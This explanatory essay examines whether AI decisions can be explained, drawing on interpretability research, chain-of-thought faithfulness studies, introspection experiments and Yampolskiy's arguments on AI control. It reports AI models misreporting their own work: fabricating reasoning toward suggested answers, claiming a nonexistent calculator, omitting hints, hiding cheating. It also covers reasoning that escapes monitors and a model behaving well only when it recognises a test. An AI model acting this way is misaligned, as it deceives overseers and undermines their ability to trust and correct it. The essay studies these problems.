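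A circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property by chance. With $n = 10$, there are $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs behaved like random strings, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so you'd expect about 1,024 that do. The chance that none would is about 1 in $10^{445}$.

The conjecture is that there is a checking program $V$ that takes a circuit $C$ and a text $\pi$, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), and meets two conditions:

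- For every circuit $C$ with the property $P$, there is a text $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

The text $\pi$ serves as an explanation. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because an input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten ones. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with the property has an explanation like this, though it may be far longer. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. With 99%, the explanation only has to be good evidence, as in Gowers' example, not a proof.

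A trained neural network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center treats this as the kind of coincidence that must have a reason in the network's structure. Extending its no-coincidence conjecture to neural networks requires random networks whose outputs look independent of each other. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved that very wide random networks behave this way only if their activation function, which each neuron applies to its summed input, averages to zero. The common ReLU function, which outputs zero when that sum is negative, fails this test but passes if shifted by the right constant.

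The center suspects that its conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it's true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. The conjecture is therefore riskier than it looks, because under that assumption, refuting a stronger version would also refute the original.

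The conjecture could be true without helping a human reader, because a text of polynomial length can be longer than the circuit it explains. The center believes the length can probably be kept nearly proportional to the circuit's size, but for a model with 7 billion weights that would still be billions of symbols. The center wants explanations for other programs to use rather than for people to read, for example to flag when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. It thinks it's unsafe to assume people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. Yampolskiy could agree with all of this. The conjecture also doesn't cover single decisions. If a model gives one odd answer, there may be no reason for it beyond the arithmetic.

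Researchers can test whether the unexplained part of a network matters by replacing it with random noise of the same size. If the network works as well as before, that part was mostly noise. If it does much worse, the unexplained part contains structure that researchers have missed. Anthropic's substitute matched the original only half the time, which suggests that some of what it missed matters.

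The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the matching sampling principle, a more testable relative of the conjecture. It says that you should be able to estimate anything at least as well by analysing a network's structure as by running the network on random inputs. Researchers can already test this on small networks. If sampling kept beating every structural method, even on networks simple enough to study thoroughly, it would be hard to keep believing that there are always reasons to find. The center's executive director calls the search for these explanations an "ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

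Repeated measurements of one model over several years, using one definition of "explained", would also help. An explained share that kept rising towards 100% would be evidence against a permanently unexplainable part, while one that levelled off under several quite different methods would be evidence for it, though never conclusive, since the next method might do better. The 2025 and 2026 figures can't show such a trend because they come from different models and measure different things.

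Yampolskiy's claim is about people, so testing it would require evidence from people. Researchers could give someone the explanation of a behaviour, change one part of the network, and see whether that person predicts the new output better than someone who hasn't read the explanation. They could already do this for the circle network or for two-digit sums. For most answers from a large model, they don't yet have an explanation complete enough for this test.

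## Can an AI explain its own decisions?

Tracing one answer through a network takes researchers a lot of work, while asking the model how it got there takes a few seconds. Language models nearly always reply with a clear, confident explanation, but a model can add numbers without being able to describe accurately how it does so.

An AI's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the process it used. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

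That explanation is easy to follow and correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe how the AI got there. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same two paths as before.

The difference matters for predicting mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 writes 85. The network's method works as long as its estimate falls between 90 and 100, so a bad estimate could produce 85 or 105. Someone who believed that the network carried the 1 would not expect 105.

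Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned the explanation from text in which people describe the school method, while training shaped how it adds by rewarding correct predictions. Neither process required the explanation to match how it adds. The medical program MYCIN didn't have this problem, because it drew its explanations from a log of the rules it had tried. A language model keeps no such log and writes its explanations as new text.

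### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to be a real explanation than one written after the answer, because the model writes it first and can then use it. Anthropic researchers asked whether such text shows the steps a model took or is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion", and they found examples of both in Haiku.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku wrote 0.8, but the trace showed that the network had actually computed the square root of 64. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate, by 5. The researchers told Haiku that they had done the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it got this number by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. (The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.) When the researchers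 suggested other final answers, Haiku's working changed to reach those instead. Suggesting different answers to the square-root problem did not change the result.

When given no suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had found the cosine with a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation and think Haiku was guessing, but their method misses too much for them to be certain.

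Most tests of chains of thought use a planted hint instead of tracing. For example, a model answers a multiple-choice question and picks B. The researchers then ask the same question with an added remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the remark almost certainly caused the change, so a complete chain of thought would mention it. This is the same method as deleting the missed payment from a loan application and running the model again. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers have to adjust for that.

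Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't simply a way to save space.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for picking a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to pick that answer almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote out false arguments for the wrong answer.

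A chain of thought can leave out a hint without being false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava pointed out in a July 2026 paper that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Suppose a hint suggests Canberra, and the model then writes down true facts about Canberra that lead it to that answer. The facts helped produce the answer, so the reasoning is accurate but incomplete. Exame reports that for some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. The figures of 25% and 39% are therefore better evidence that chains of thought are incomplete than that they are false, although Haiku's chain of thought about the cosine was clearly false.

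How much a model's written reasoning reveals also depends on the subject. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used hints on maths problems and general questions to compare models that write out their reasoning with models that do some or all of it in internal numbers. A monitor's ability to tell that a model had relied on the hint depended more on the task, and on how much of the model's inner workings the monitor could see, than on the kind of model. One factor was whether the correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. In arithmetic, the steps have to lead to the result, so a model that takes the answer from a hint may have to write down a wrong step, whereas on many other questions it can write a plausible argument for any of the options.

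Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards doesn't reliably fill the gaps in its stated reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, meaning reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every one of them tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, and their chains of thought often didn't discuss it.

A chain of thought can be useful evidence about a model's decisions even when it is incomplete, but it's a mistake to treat it as a full record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reading it can be far more effective for spotting misbehaviour than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Training may also make it more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep information about its output in the reasoning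 that precedes it, without telling the model which behaviours anyone will look for. After this training, other programs that read the reasoning could better predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

### Reasoning that never gets written down

Until recently there was a good argument that a model's hardest reasoning had to appear in the text it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on how standard language models work. Each piece of text passes through a fixed number of layers, and a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The early layers therefore can't use a result from the last layer, even when the model moves on to the next word, unless the model writes that result down.

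A model with 100 layers can do a calculation that needs 1,000 steps in a row, each depending on the one before, only if it writes down its intermediate results. So for a long enough problem, the chain of thought is part of the computation, like the carried digits in a sum on paper. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, still expected this limit to hold in the near future.

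The limit rose a long way within the year. For its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI gave models maths problems to solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student at maths competitions about 40 minutes (ifeng, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The best of the earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are, and the model doesn't necessarily follow the student's steps. A student may spend half an hour on dead ends that the model avoids because it has seen something similar. Still, someone reading the output would see only a correct answer to a hard problem.

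In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what goes into one. Reasoning without a chain improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model after its initial training on large amounts of text).

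Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the average surprise is 3 bits per piece of text, the perplexity is 2³ = 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. It is plausible that models with lower perplexity do more unwritten reasoning. To predict what follows "36 + 59 =", a model has to work out the sum without writing down any steps, so training it to predict better probably also trains it to do more of this work at once. draganover (2026) collected further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and wants every leading lab to publish the figures, as OpenAI has.

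Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent architectural change at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before each piece of the chain of thought. draganover mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which reuses its layers several times before it writes each word. A 100-layer model that went through its layers four times could do up to 400 steps in a row between one word and the next. The text would then record a smaller part of the work, even if every word of it were true.

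OpenAI's earlier research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes out little of its reasoning, the Russian business magazine Инк reported. The small model is easier to follow but needs more computing power, which adds up over millions of requests.

Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can control its chain of thought isn't necessarily hiding anything. But they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

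### Reasoning nobody can read

Sometimes a model writes out its reasoning, but people can't make sense of it. DeepSeek noticed this in R1-Zero, an early version of R1 that it had trained by rewarding correct answers without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. The model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow. Later in 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, in which words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "watchers" appear repeatedly where their ordinary meanings don't fit.

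Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other AI models could follow, then gave the final answer in clear prose. The reasoning got less readable as the questions got harder.

When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seemed to be more than padding. But when he had models answer the same question many times, the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. He couldn't determine whether the strange words carry meaning, are left over from training, or do something else.

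If the unreadable words do carry meaning, this is close to what Yampolskiy meant by incomprehensibility, because the text would be part of the real computation and no reader could understand it. It is weak evidence for his stronger claim that no human ever could, since hardly anyone has tried to learn what the words mean. It also isn't inevitable, because although training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the text readable, developers can change the training.

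### People make up reasons too

Yampolskiy wasn't surprised that neural networks have trouble explaining themselves, because he thinks people are black boxes too. Most people can't say how they recognise a face or what attracts them to a particular person. They can pick out a friend in a crowd instantly, but would struggle to describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same.

His more striking evidence comes from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a different picture to each half of one patient's brain. The left half, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. When he pointed to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and a shovel with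 his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the half that could talk hadn't seen any snow. When they asked him why he had chosen the shovel, he said at once that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

People with intact brains do something similar. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the chosen photo so they could explain the choice, but in 3 of the 15 rounds used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. The reasons people gave for swapped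 photos were about as specific and confident as their reasons for real choices.

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found a similar failure in language models. They gave the models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models began to choose A for other questions even when it was wrong, and explained their choices with arguments about the subject. Of 426 such explanations that the researchers read, one mentioned the pattern.

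Yampolskiy concludes that unexplainability probably affects "all sufficiently complex intelligences". I don't think the experiments support that conclusion, because in each one the researchers knew or discovered the explanation. Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew about the snow, Johansson's team had swapped the photos, and Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by counting. The experiments show that people can be poor sources on why they made a decision, and that an outsider with a good experiment can do better. That is a reason to test AI systems from outside, but it doesn't show that nobody can explain them.

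The human evidence also has limits. Split-brain patients are few and have unusual brains, and most people don't care much which of two strangers they find more attractive. A chess player explaining a long calculation or an accountant explaining a tax bill is probably far more reliable, because they worked through the steps consciously or on paper.

### What a model can find out about itself

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that even comparing a model's explanations to human "rationalisation" suggests more introspection than takes place. When you ask a model to explain an answer, it runs again and predicts text that fits the request. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the network's activity while it produced the answer. If the model can't access that information,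 its explanation can reflect it only by luck.

Sarkar calls a chatbot's explanations of its own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are meant to explain. In his example, two New York lawyers filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT answered that it was and that he could find it in legal databases, but this answer was no more reliable than the first. Sarkar proposes that chatbots add a warning that they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer to help users judge it.

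His advice is sensible, but his argument depends on a condition. A language model does have access to some of its earlier activity. When it writes its explanation, the attention mechanism can read numbers that the network computed while processing the question and the answer. The model can't look up its training data or read its weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses the earlier activity it can access.

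Haiku does have one useful kind of self-knowledge. Anthropic's researchers asked it which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an apparently made-up name, and it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Inside the network, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the researchers artificially switched off the "can't answer" features, Haiku named a sport more or less at random, so its original reply reflected a real internal state. But this signal can be wrong. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write, perhaps because recognising his name was enough to switch off those features.

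Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity that represents a concept, added it to the network while the model was running, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model he tried, detected the addition and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It did so before it had written anything related to the concept, so it can't have identified the concept from its own text. When he added nothing, it almost never reported an unusual thought.

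Lindsey also ran what amounts to a choice-blindness test. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence about a painting, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that it was an accident. But when he retroactively added the "bread" pattern to the network's activity from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for saying it. The model was checking its earlier activity to decide whether it had meant the word, which is more access than Sarkar allows for.

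Training seems to help models explain themselves. Belinda Li and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), used interpretability methods to find facts about a model's inner workings, then trained models to describe those facts. A model usually learned to describe itself better than a different model could describe it, even when the other model was more capable. But the training needed correct descriptions, which researchers have only for the parts of a network they have already analysed.

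So "cannot" is too strong, at least as a permanent limit. But a 20% detection rate in ideal conditions is still far from an explanation of a loan refusal, and Sarkar's warning label would be about right for the reasons a chatbot gives today for its answers.

### Do people expect more of AI than of each other?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that it would be a disaster for regulators to insist that AI systems explain their decisions. He argued that people can't explain how they do most things, and that asking them to forces them to make up a story. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues developed this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Nobody asks a judge to explain a decision by describing her neurons, so they think it's unreasonable to ask a machine for the equivalent. People explain their decisions in terms of what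 they believe and want, and Zerilli and his colleagues argue that this kind of explanation should usually be enough for AI too.

Sarkar agrees that explanations between people rarely describe mechanisms and usually work fine. A user who asks an AI for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the network came up with it. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials showed that it was effective.

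These arguments work well against Yampolskiy's standard, which explanations between people don't meet either, but less well against the ordinary demand that stated reasons be the real ones. When a bank manager invents a reason for refusing a loan, people call it a lie rather than accept it as normal human psychology. If the real reason was the applicant's ethnicity, they call it discrimination.

There are also good reasons to hold AI to a higher standard than people in some situations. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended this double standard in a 2022 reply to Zerilli and his co-authors, using automated transport as one of their examples. The simplest reason is probably scale. A loan officer with an unconscious prejudice affects the few hundred people whose applications they handle, but a bank can use one model for every applicant in the country. People also have a lifetime of practice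 at guessing what other people are thinking, and much of it doesn't carry over to a system that adds two numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

It's much easier to check an AI's stated reason than a person's. A bank can remove a missed payment from an applicant's file, run the model again in a few seconds to see whether the decision changes, and repeat the test for a thousand applicants. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the original file. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that for this kind of reason, algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect than it is in people, provided that the law requires companies to keep the necessary records. A bank that relies on the model's own account of a refusal, when it could have run the test, has much less of an excuse than a person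 who honestly doesn't know their own reasons.

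## What follows for AI safety if some decisions cannot be explained?

A bank can check a loan refusal by rerunning its model, because it has the application and knows what question to ask. But the developers of a more capable system may have to explain something it did that nobody expected. Yampolskiy warned that if they can't, they would be unable to diagnose the system's failures, people would get used to accepting answers without reasons, and the system could give false explanations that people would believe.

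### How serious are the dangers?

Accident investigators have identified a dangerous design in a self-driving car without needing to know why its network mislabelled a pedestrian, although Yampolskiy wrote that with only a black box it is "impossible to understand causes of failure and improve system safety". In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road.

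Investigators could learn from the self-driving car's logs because engineers had built the car from separate parts that passed readable data to each other. If one large network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, the logs would have contained far less useful information.

There is good evidence that people accept AI answers too easily. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, although all the radiologists could see the images themselves.

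Explanations don't necessarily keep people from trusting an AI too much. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that adding explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Feedback probably protects people better. Someone who relies on a weather forecast finds out the next day if it was wrong, so Yampolskiy's fear that nobody would notice when a trusted system began to give bad answers applies mainly where feedback is slow or absent.

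His warning about believable lies has held up best. Current models already learn to make wrong answers convincing, even though nobody asks them to. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, a standard method, and measured how well people could judge the answers. The models got no better at the tasks, but people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems.

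Yampolskiy was also surprised that some researchers wanted to make people the targets of competing explanations. He meant a 2018 proposal called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In a 2024 test by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% of the time without one. So competing explanations can help people find the truth, at least when the debaters can quote from a text and the facts are simple.

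### From unexplainable to uncontrollable

Yampolskiy uses these limits to argue that nobody can control advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview he said that "to have meaningful control, you have to understand the situation", including what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists unexplainability and incomprehensibility under one of fifteen headings of evidence from safety research. Other headings include the difficulty of predicting, confining and switching off an AI.

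Yampolskiy's main argument hardly depends on whether AI can explain its decisions. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it ignores the order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has decided that exercise would do them good. Obeying more literally lets a foolish or malicious order do more harm, but relying more on the machine's judgement leaves the person less in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both control and safety.

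Explanation matters more in his argument from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. The theorem shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so no automatic test can sort all possible AIs into safe and unsafe. Stuart Russell and other safety researchers reply that people don't need a test that works for every possible program, because they design the AI and can choose a design they know to be safe.

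Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts it will happen. He judged from conference attendance that about 1% of AI researchers worked on safety. If each were ten times as productive as other researchers, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. This estimate is poor because conference attendance is weak evidence of which companies can afford to train the largest models, and several of those companies have safety teams.

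A better answer for him would be that developers choose the training procedure but not the method the network learns, so in an important sense they don't design the network. Russell says people lose the advantage of designing an AI if they use methods that guarantee they won't understand how it works. If neural networks are permanently unexplainable, training them is such a method. But Rice's theorem still wouldn't show that any particular network can't be checked, only that no single test works on all programs.

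It also doesn't follow that people must understand a system to control it. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy, pointed out that the simplified explanations parents give needn't harm their children. Yampolskiy agreed, but said that someone who relies on a wiser adviser has given up control, even if things turn out well. In the 2022 paper, he compares humanity's choice to that of a baby, who is well looked after but not in charge.

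To control something, you need to observe the results you care about and be able to stop it. Both are possible without an explanation. A taxi passenger may know nothing about engines or the driver's thoughts, but can see whether the car is going the right way and ask to get out. This works only if the driver isn't trying to cheat the passenger. A driver who wanted to kidnap the passenger could take a plausible route and lock the doors.

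So Yampolskiy's conclusion rests mostly on his arguments, elsewhere in the paper, that an advanced AI would work against people and could defeat their tests and off switches. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom he quotes, think that greater intelligence isn't a threat if the AI only tries to help people achieve their own goals. To rely on that, people would have to know the AI's goals, which is a lot to know about a neural network but far less than a complete explanation of every decision.

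Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, and notes that nobody has produced a proof. That's a reasonable demand of a company that wants to build a superintelligence, but the lack of a proof isn't evidence that control is impossible, which nobody has proved either. He also sets an extremely high standard, writing that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety", though most people would see a large difference between a 1% risk of extinction and a 50% risk.

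### Keep trying to understand

The most direct response is to improve interpretability until people can see what a model is doing. Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. For example, nobody has caught a model thinking deceitful thoughts outside artificial experiments, so people argue about deception from theory, which some find convincing and others laughable. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, and Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

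Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, but he worried that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

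His best evidence was an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that people can sometimes diagnose a model without a complete explanation. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and developers checking a new model don't know that.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can describe a model whose weights take up terabytes in a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If that were possible, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter description can cover the main patterns, but it loses the unusual cases, which are often the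 dangerous ones.

Critics think methods for explaining AI decisions have a poor record. One method highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter to a model's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced the values in some of the model's layers with random ones. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, but the explanation was less accurate when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 the company's researchers gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, partly because they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

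Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. This is closer to Amodei's position than it sounds, since a scan for deceit wouldn't have to summarise a model, just as an MRI scan doesn't summarise a patient. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about the terabytes in a model works well against a short explanation of everything the model does, but it doesn't rule out a short, recognisable sign of one dangerous property.

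Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe, because a deceptive AI could fake its words more easily than its internal processes. By May 2025 he had changed his mind. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that no current approach, including testing a model's behavior from outside, will produce highly reliable checks on a superintelligence. Researchers might find signs of deception in a network, but Nanda doesn't see how they could show that there is none, since they might have missed it. It isn't clear whether they would have to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

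He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Other layers include having a second AI read the model's chain of thought, asking many copies of a model the same question to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt it to misbehave. He also does not rule out AI systems advancing the research themselves, because he finds it hard to predict what thousands of them could discover.

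Nanda's team at Google DeepMind then changed its own work accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of November 2025, it gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim and turned to problems where it could measure whether its methods helped. Nanda had already called himself a convert to probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise one thing from a network's internal numbers, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

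The leading example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to noticing a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complicated ones.

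Nobody had a complete explanation of any of Sonnet 4.5's decisions, but a partial understanding of the model exposed a problem that ordinary testing had missed. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher than 8%.

The target year for Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems is only weeks away, and researchers still disagree about whether they understand most of a model's neurons or less than 0.01% of its workings. Detecting most problems is much easier than achieving the reliability that Nanda thinks is out of reach, but it is probably not enough for a system clever enough to hide the rest.

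### Trust what works

People also rely on many things they can't explain. Alex London, the philosopher who used aspirin as his example, concluded that good evidence of accuracy should often count for more than an explanation. Medical theories also have a poor record. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often kill them. The reasoning made sense, but in a randomised trial of two of the drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

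Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave this attitude a philosophical basis in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism. You are justified in trusting a computer's result, they argue, if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. They name four kinds of evidence for this:

- checks that the software works as intended and that its results match the world
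- tests of whether the results hold up when the assumptions change
- the record of similar methods that succeeded or failed
- the judgement of experts

Reliability on past cases can be misleading. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, trained on the same records, had learned the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The records showed this pattern because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers had to assume that the network had learned something similar, and they rejected it. Its high accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it measured how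 well the network predicted what happened under the old treatment.

Rare failures are another difficulty. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each decision, the chance of $n$ decisions in a row without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this falls to 5% when $n$ is about three million. So you need about three million successes in a row, on realistic cases, before you can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. A hospital could eventually collect that many, but nobody can when a single failure might be a catastrophe.

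Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI that can recognise a test, as Sonnet 4.5 could, may behave differently because it is being tested. This makes test results weaker evidence that the AI is safe.

Proof checking avoids all of these problems because it covers every case at once and doesn't depend on how anyone found the answer, so mathematicians could be confident in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them could read. It also works for software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, and its developers proved mathematically that its translations are correct. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested it and several ordinary compilers with randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs in the ordinary compilers. In CompCert they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover, and after the developers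 fixed those, they found no more wrong translations in about six years of computer time.

An AI could write software along with a proof that it meets a specification, and nobody would have to understand how the AI came up with either. But somebody has to write down exactly what counts as correct, which is harder than it sounds. If you ask for a program that sorts a list and specify only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. You also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

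A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains exactly the same items as its input. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a fair loan decision or a wise economic policy, let alone for "do no harm". Yampolskiy quotes researchers who point out that even a perfect proof about an AI's actions wouldn't cover the consequences of those actions, because no complete mathematical model of the world exists. So a proof checker can replace understanding in mathematics and much of programming, but most of the decisions that worry safety researchers have no specification to check against.

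### Allow only decisions that people can understand

Regulators could instead ban opaque systems from important decisions. Yampolskiy's objection, again, is that the best decision may not be an explainable one.

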